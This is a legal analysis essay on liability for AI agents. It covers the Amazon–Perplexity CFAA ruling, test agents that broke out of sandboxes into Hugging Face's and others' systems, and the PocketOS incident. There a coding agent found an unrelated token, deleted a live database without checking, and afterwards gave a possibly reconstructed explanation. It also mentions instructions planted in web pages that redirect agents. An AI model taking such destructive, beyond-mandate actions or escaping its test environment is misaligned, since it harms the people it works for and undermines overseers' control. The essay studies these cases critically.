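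- **The Assistant** could not have done so, because the statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that means a person or an organisation. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool," the court wrote.
- **Perplexity** never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. It received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entry.
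- **The user** was the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

*Power Ventures* did not rule out this conclusion. The court observed that its earlier decision had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether Power was authorised to do so. It also compared a case in which a browser extension had collected only data that Facebook's owner, Meta, had already sent to users' computers. The court acknowledged that the Assistant did more than collect data, so neither precedent was a perfect match.

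Because the CFAA is a criminal statute, the court read any ambiguity in favour of the defendant. If Perplexity had violated the statute, the customers who asked it to shop for them might also have been helping it to commit a crime, and the court doubted that Congress wanted that.

The California statute defines access more broadly, to include "causing input to" a computer, and also covers causing a computer to be accessed. But the court held that the two claims must succeed or fail together, since both depended on who accessed the computer or caused the access. This is the least convincing part of the opinion. If Perplexity's servers send the Assistant an instruction to click "Buy", and the click sends an order to Amazon, Perplexity seems to have helped cause the input, even if the user caused it too.

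According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Customers who disliked shopping through the Assistant would probably blame the Assistant, because they had chosen to use it.

The court limited its ruling, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It did not rule on tort claims, or on whether, on different facts, Perplexity's control of the Assistant might amount to entry. In a footnote, it preserved Amazon's right to regulate its customers through its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court also did not decide whether the access was authorised or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the statute requires. The ruling concerned only a preliminary order, so the case went back to the lower court.

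### Which machine sent the request

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision as better law than the order it replaced. EFF, a digital-rights group that had supported Perplexity in the appeal, called the decision legally and technically correct. It considered questions about the AI's "intent" irrelevant because the Assistant is a tool.

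EFF is right that the Assistant's own aims could not make it liable. But someone has to have intended the access, and if the Assistant is a tool, we have to ask whether the user did. The answer is easy when a user asks for batteries from Amazon. If a planted instruction on a web page sent the Assistant into the user's bank account instead, the court's reasoning would treat the user as having accessed the bank without intending to.

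Wu's more basic objection is that the court relied on the browser running on the user's computer, but many agents now run on the provider's machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. If Perplexity moved the Assistant to its own servers, the user's request, the purchase and every click could stay the same, yet Perplexity would be communicating directly with Amazon. *Power Ventures* might then apply, and Amazon's refusal could be decisive.

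A lack of direct communication also can't be enough to show that someone did not access a computer. A criminal who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to raid a company's database never connects to the database from his own machine, but no court would say the laptop's owner broke in. Perplexity differs because the laptop's owner asked for the shopping. The court's words "by themselves" leave room for this distinction, though the court did not develop it.

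Wu proposes that courts presume an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's permission to enter. A platform could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular access served the ends of the company behind the agent. Wu takes this test from agency law, in which delegated authority reaches only as far as the purpose for which the principal gave it, but applies it to the company because software can't hold or exceed authority. Wu thinks Perplexity would win because, on the evidence so far, it used what it saw in customers' accounts only to do what those customers had asked.

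This is a better account of why the laptop thief is guilty and Perplexity is not. It also brings back the question of purpose, which *Van Buren* had largely removed. Wu could answer that purpose here decides whose access it was, not whether authorised access became unauthorised, but Amazon, which never sees the user's instruction, would still have to prove Perplexity's purpose. Wu suggests that Amazon could examine the requests its servers receive and obtain the rest of the evidence from Perplexity during the lawsuit. That may not be enough where one visit serves two purposes. If an agent opened a customer's order history to answer a question, and the provider then kept it to study shopping habits, the requests Amazon received would look ordinary.

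Wu's test also offers little guidance on planted instructions. An agent that follows one is no longer acting for the user, but it isn't acting for the provider either. Since the presumption is overcome only when the agent serves the provider's own ends, the provider would seem to keep the user's permission for something the user never wanted.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who hosts McCarthy's post, raises a different worry in his comments on it. If the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon may be able to sue the user. He also expects courts to examine how each provider helps its users, and to treat some providers as the real actors once their help goes beyond a limit that nobody has yet defined. Wu notes that Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use forbidden agents, and that nothing in the record suggests it has closed the account of anyone using the Assistant.

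### Since the ruling

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reports. In its petition, Amazon called Perplexity's product "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

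On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation is unproven. But the August ruling relied on a description of which computer communicates with which, and the court limited its holding to the record before it, so new evidence about those connections could change the outcome.

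The same week, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use they had accepted as customers. Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them.

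Constantin observes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. This helps a platform because a customer who has agreed not to send an AI agent breaks the contract by sending one, whatever the agent or its maker intended. But Meta and Perplexity are not necessarily parties to that contract, and a platform has good reasons not to sue its own customers.

### When no human chose to enter

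In Amazon's case a human wanted the agent to visit the site, but no human chose to enter Hugging Face's systems when OpenAI's test agents broke into them in July 2026. The main obstacle to CFAA liability for the break-in is therefore the statute's word "intentionally".

On the Ninth Circuit's reading, the agents do not count as "whoever" under the statute, even if they meant to get in. The statute does apply to companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI would also have a harder time than Perplexity arguing that someone else did the accessing, because there was no customer and the agents were working on OpenAI's own test. Under Wu's approach, too, the task was OpenAI's, and Hugging Face had given nobody permission that OpenAI could inherit.

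But OpenAI would be liable only if it accessed those systems intentionally, and its staff had tried to keep the agents off the internet. The law attributes employees' aims to their company, but the Restatement limits that treatment to persons, which would exclude the agents. Wu, citing the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, holds that present AI systems lack intentions in the human sense, so the intent the statute requires must be a human's. If that is right, the claim fails because no human intended to access the systems.

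In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the law required him to have intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. His intent covered machines he had not individually chosen, because he had written the program to get into computers like them. OpenAI's staff gave their agents a hacking exercise that called for similar skills, but they believed the environment was closed and were not aiming to get into computers outside it.

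Anthropic's incidents are closer cases. Its staff told Claude to break into a machine, and Claude broke into real ones, but the staff meant a practice target and believed Claude could not reach a real one. When Congress changed the statute's mental element from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, a Senate committee explained that it did not want to catch people who accidentally open somebody else's files. An organisation whose misconfigured test accidentally gets into another company's database has a fair claim to the same protection, at least until it finds out. If its staff had noticed and let the run continue, the access from then on would be much easier to call intentional.

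Lawyers have not agreed on what to conclude about these incidents, and no court has ruled on whether a company "intentionally accesses" a computer when only its AI agent set out to do so.

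## Fault and liability when no human intended the harm

If nobody meant an AI agent to do harm, a prosecutor or claimant can still try to prove that a human was at fault in some lesser way. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, sets out four levels of fault. For a harmful result, they are roughly:

| Level | The person's state of mind |
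|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is their conscious aim |
| Knowledge | They are aware that the result is practically certain |
| Recklessness | They consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result |
| Negligence | They should be aware of such a risk but are not |

Criminal recklessness and negligence also require conduct that grossly deviates from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do. Civil negligence is easier to prove because an ordinary failure to take reasonable care is enough.

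Purpose and knowledge correspond roughly to direct and oblique intent. The line between recklessness and negligence depends on whether the person noticed the risk. A hospital manager who read a warning that the claims agent often sends too many pages, and connected the agent to complete patient records anyway, could be reckless. A manager who should have looked into the risk but never thought about it could be negligent at most.

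### How a coding agent deleted a company's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage their bookings. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, who wrote it before anyone had recovered the data. In outline:

1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system for testing.
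2. It found that some login details did not match, and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token, a string of characters that authorises commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent the command. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume, which held the live data and its backups. This took nine seconds.

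PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says he had no idea it could also delete data. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had lost three months of reservations. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Railway later restored everything from separate disaster backups within half an hour of its chief executive speaking to Crane.

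When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and had not checked. If that is accurate, it deleted a volume on purpose, to fix the login problem, but it did not delete live data purposely or knowingly. Recklessness is harder to rule out. "I guessed" could mean that the agent noticed the risk and carried on, which would be reckless in a person, or that it never considered the risk, which would be negligent at most. The agent wrote this after the damage, so it may have constructed the explanation from the result. Its reasoning record from just before the command would be better evidence.

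Crane calls the reply a confession that the agent broke every safety rule it had. But the rule the agent quoted about destructive actions covers only commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so deleting a storage volume violates the rule's spirit but not its wording.

The agent cannot be sued, so a claimant would have to look to the people and companies involved. Crane did not consciously disregard the token's power if he did not know about it. He might still have been negligent in leaving the token where an agent could find it, and in relying on backups that Railway's documentation said would be deleted with the volume. Railway knew how its system worked, and Crane says its customers had asked for more limited tokens for years. Its chief executive told Leib that the agent had used an old route that lacked the delayed deletion Railway had built in elsewhere. This suggests that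 Railway understood the danger of instant deletion and had partly addressed it. Crane also cites a bug that Cursor's staff acknowledged in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite instructions to stop. Crane's claims are allegations, and he had an obvious reason to emphasise other companies' failures.

Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. This is true of the access Railway's system allowed, but PocketOS had not given the agent that token for its task, just as an employer has not given a cleaner a master key that the cleaner finds in a drawer.

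A rental business that sued any of these companies for negligence would have to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused its loss. Many American courts reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, so a contract claim against PocketOS might be more likely to succeed. Neither claim would require proof of the agent's intent.

### Holding people to objective standards

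Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if liability depends on intention and AI agents have none, a company could escape liability by giving an agent work that people used to do. They argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

One proposal would adapt two methods that courts already use when they cannot tell what someone was thinking. The first is to ascribe intention, by presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The second is to apply an objective standard. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program would have to behave reasonably. Similarly, a 2023 Senate bill on finance would have made people liable for securities violations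 involving AI without proof of a guilty mind, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations.

The best argument for judging AI programs without asking about their intent rests on Ayres and Balkin's view that protecting human freedom is the main justification for considering states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how others would take his words, because people who fear prosecution may avoid lawful speech too. An AI program has no such freedom to protect and does not hold back lawful speech for fear of prosecution.

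For example, a language model might invent crimes and attribute them to a politician. A journalist who did this would be liable only if they knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a potentially defective product, so liability would depend on whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and warnings, and not on what the model knew.

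A negligence standard for AI can also burden its designers, who have freedom of their own. An AI company could be liable for carelessness where a newspaper would be liable only for recklessness, and it might respond by making its model refuse to discuss politicians' misconduct. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid discouraging useful innovation, but they offer little evidence.

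The proposed presumption that an AI agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions goes too far if courts take it literally. It was foreseeable that deleting a volume without checking might destroy live data, so the PocketOS agent would count as having intended to destroy that data. This would erase the distinction between accident and intent, much as Ashton's idea of implicit aim does. Asking whether PocketOS, Cursor or Railway took reasonable precautions leads to a more sensible result and doesn't require the presumption.

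Objective standards also have a gap. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of harm from agents. If everyone had taken reasonable care and the agent had still deleted the database, the rental businesses would have no negligence claim against anyone.

### Treating intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay agree that courts do not need to find that a machine has a mind, but they would give more weight to how it behaves. They regard intent as a tool that serves different purposes in different areas of law. In contract law, it determines which promises are binding. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm had to go through with the sale because he had appeared serious. In criminal law, intent helps determine how much someone is to blame, and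 in tort law it identifies conduct that justifies wider liability. Courts in all these areas infer or impute intent.

They separate three layers of questions about AI:

- **Status:** is the AI a legal person, with rights of its own?
- **Attribution:** should the law treat its conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and who is responsible for it?
- **Governance:** how should regulation, insurance and liability rules manage the risk?

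A court could therefore treat an agent's conduct as intentional in a tort claim without allowing the agent to own property or be convicted of a crime. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to do so, which might apply to the PocketOS case as follows.

| Factor | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | High, since nobody had suggested deleting anything |
| Goal persistence | Some, since it looked for a token to carry out its fix |
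| Inducement of reliance | Cursor advertised safeguards against destructive commands |
| Opacity | The published explanation dates from after the deletion |
| Deployment context | Business records, not health care or a service for children |

If courts treat an agent's behaviour as legally meaningless, every company involved can point to the agent's autonomy and deny responsibility. This approach prevents that. But of the factors it uses, only autonomy and persistence concern what the agent was doing. Reliance, opacity and context are reasons for wanting to hold someone liable. An agent does not become more purposeful because its developer cannot explain it or because a hospital uses it. A court that called the agent's conduct "intentional" for those reasons would be announcing a decision to impose liability, and it would be clearer to state the reasons directly.

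Gervais and Nay rely on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to a chatbot. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let the case continue without deciding whether the chatbot had a mind. It focused on the company's design choices and whether harm was foreseeable. This shows that courts can manage without AI personhood, but it supports Ayres and Balkin just as well, because the court did not need to find that anyone, human or machine, intended the harm.

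### What an agent's apparent aim can prove

Gervais and Nay describe an agent's conduct as evidence about the choices of the people behind it. That is a sound use of it, but it takes several steps. Suppose a rental business wanted to use the agent's search for a token to prove that Cursor's maker was negligent. It would have to show that:

1. the agent looked for the token in order to get around an obstacle
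2. agents of this kind tend to do that
3. Cursor's maker knew this, or should have known it
4. a reasonable precaution would have prevented the loss.

The agent's apparent aim shows only that it was trying to get around an obstacle, and perhaps adds a little to the evidence that similar agents do so. One surprising act reveals little about what people at Cursor's maker expected beforehand, so the best evidence of what they knew would be test results, complaints and internal messages from before 24 April.

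Gervais and Nay argue that as evidence of persistent and deceptive behaviour accumulates, including from their own experiments, companies will find it harder to plead ignorance. Such evidence helps to show that a company *should* have known about a risk, but recklessness requires that somebody actually knew. Gervais and Nay reply that courts could infer knowledge from wilful blindness if a company declined to stress-test its system. But the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that this doctrine, which also came up in the Mythos 5 incident, requires deliberate avoidance. A company that skipped the tests to save money might be careless without meeting that standard.

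Elsewhere, they would let the agent's behaviour partly replace proof about people. They suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a company that cannot explain its system, or require less evidence linking the system's design to the harm. They also find "functional intent" where a system's capabilities match the injury. The PocketOS agent could delete a database and did, but the same match exists in any accident a machine causes.

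Whether that is acceptable depends on what is at stake. When a victim seeks compensation, it may be fair to require somewhat less proof, because the company holds the logs and can buy insurance. In a criminal trial, requiring less proof would risk convicting a person because of a machine's apparent intent. Gervais and Nay seem to recognise this, since they would reserve criminal law for people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems. They would perhaps also create new endangerment offences, which punish someone for creating an unjustifiable risk even if no harm follows.

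### Agents with duties of their own

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues would prefer to prevent harm rather than only compensate for it afterwards. They would require developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes settings. They are mainly concerned about government, where a human official can refuse an illegal order but an agent designed only to be loyal might carry it out. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being sued afterwards.

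O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. The law already does roughly the reverse for young children, who have rights but few duties. Critics object that an agent is only a tool, and that after a stabbing we blame the person and not the knife. They reply that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, requiring it to do so would be reasonable.

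Most crimes require a mental state. To find one in an agent, courts could look at its instructions, its reasoning record, research on its internal states, or all of these together. One possible rule is that an agent "knows" any information in its input. That would be easy to apply, but in the hospital case it would mean that the agent knew about the psychiatric notes as soon as it loaded the twenty-year record, even if it never registered them. Another option is to drop the mental element. An agent would then break a rule if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

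The PocketOS case suggests a limit to this approach. If the agent believed it was deleting test data in its own user's account, it had no reason to think it was doing anything illegal. A disposition to obey the law should prevent deliberate crimes better than mistakes. It might also be unreliable, since the agent already had a written rule against destructive commands and did not apply it to an obviously similar case. O'Keefe and colleagues want obedience to the law to be built into an agent's design, not just written in its instructions, but developers would still have to show that the design works.

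Somebody also has to answer for a breach. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and would require developers and principals to ensure their agents follow the law. The agent's duty would then serve mainly as a standard for judging the people responsible for the agent.

### Punishing the agent

Gabriel Hallevy proposed that an AI system could itself be guilty of a crime. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Hallevy described three models of liability. In the first, a person who uses an AI system as an innocent instrument is guilty of the resulting crime. In the second, a programmer or user can be liable for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of their conduct. In the third, the AI system is directly liable if it commits the forbidden act with the required mental state (mens rea). Like Dennett, Hallevy thought that mens rea does not require emotion,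 and concluded that a machine could have it. The machine's punishment might be deletion or a period out of use.

The case for punishing an AI system directly is strongest when the system does something seriously wrong and no person is to blame. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined such cases in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and concluded that punishment was not justified. They thought it could express condemnation on behalf of victims and might deter developers who stood to lose a valuable system, and they did not think existing legal theory ruled it out. But they argued that it would require major changes to criminal law and might create pressure to give AI systems rights, while more modest reforms, such as wider civil liability and making a designated person responsible for a system, could achieve most of the benefits.

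Gervais and Nay add that nobody can deter or shame an AI system, and that any penalty falls on its developer or deployer anyway. In the PocketOS case, withdrawing Claude Opus 4.6 would also have penalised all its other users. Gervais and Nay prefer to compare AI systems to animals. Owners are strictly liable for harm by animals they know to be abnormally dangerous, regardless of whether the animal had a guilty mind. They must pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. By analogy, a deployer's liability could depend more on what it knew about an agent's habits than on what the agent was trying to do when it caused the harm.

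Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, that making AI agents legal persons would not solve the problem of enforcement. The law has treated corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers as persons, but always with human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace, and an AI agent may have no such officeholders. Rajagopalan tests five kinds of liability, including negligence and strict liability, and finds that each fails at some point when nobody can identify the agent's developer or deployer. Personhood would let a victim name the agent in a lawsuit, but it would not provide a representative, any money, or a way to stop the agent.

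Rajagopalan instead proposes six requirements based on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the agent's life, and a means of suspending the agent. These would have added little in the PocketOS case, where everyone knew which companies were involved and the difficulty was dividing responsibility among them. They would matter more for an anonymous agent. But people who release agents anonymously are the least likely to register them, so the scheme would probably depend on hosting and payment companies refusing to serve unregistered agents.

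### When a defendant blames the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Defendants therefore cannot avoid liability by pointing to the agent's intention, and claimants do not have to prove it. Claimants must still prove every element of the underlying claim, which in negligence means a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, causation and loss.

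AB 316 expressly preserves other defences, as well as evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If a California rental business sued PocketOS, the company could not defend itself simply by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would find and use an unrelated token, and that Railway should bear part of the loss. The foreseeability argument relies on much the same facts as the forbidden defence, so the agent's autonomy can still affect the outcome.

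### European product liability

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

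The intentions of the agent and the manufacturer are irrelevant under the directive. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

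Proving a defect in an AI agent could be very difficult for a patient who has never seen its logs. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence
- the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent this kind of damage, or
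- an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

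These rules would help some victims of AI agents, but probably not those in the two cases discussed here. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so neither PocketOS nor a rental company could recover anything. The directive does cover medically recognised psychological harm, so the hospital patient might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer if the disclosure of her notes made her ill. A breach of privacy alone would not be enough. For such a breach, a patient in Europe could claim against the hospital under Article 82 of the GDPR, where the agent's intention would again be irrelevant. She would have to prove an infringement and the damage it caused, and the hospital would have to pay unless it proved that it was not in any way responsible.

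In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that do require fault. To benefit from its main presumption, a claimant would generally have had to show that:

1. the defendant had broken a duty of care intended to prevent the damage
2. this fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output
3. the output had caused the damage.

A court could then have presumed that the fault caused the output. This would have helped claimants who could prove that a company skipped a safety test but not that the test would have changed what the agent did. The presumption concerned the human's fault and did not depend on the agent's aim. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. (Gervais and Nay mistakenly date the withdrawal to early 2024.) National law therefore still governs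 most claims based on fault.

### American policy and proposed laws

In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House had argued for relying on existing liability law instead of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. But this warning does not give victims grounds to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, and "no one could be liable under current law".

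Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to talking about agents as if they were people. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, adds that Ferguson wants to use existing powers before considering new laws, and expects audit trails to show what happened. According to Brinsa, Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of control, the logs later showed that it had done what it was told.

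The PocketOS agent was instructed to do routine work but chose on its own to delete the data. Calling it a tool keeps attention on the companies involved, but a log of its instructions would not explain why it deleted the data.

The FTC can act against unfair business practices without proving that a company or its agent intended any harm. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits do not outweigh it. Individuals cannot sue under this law. Ferguson may also want evidence of what a company knew, at least when a customer misuses its product. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake reviews. According to Brinsa's summary, Ferguson considers a provider liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product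 to break the law. In September 2026, the FTC opened an investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly covering incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

Two proposals in Congress would change what claimants have to prove. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A claimant would presumably have to show that the limits were inadequate and that this caused the harm. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, so disputes would mainly concern causation and loss. As Stanciuc describes them, neither would require proof of what the agent intended.

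Trahan's approach would fill the gap Hawthorne identifies, because victims could be compensated even when everyone had been careful. But it could make developers pay for risks that other companies can control more easily. Anthropic had no obvious way to know that PocketOS's files contained a powerful token, whereas Railway could have required confirmation before its system deleted a customer's data.
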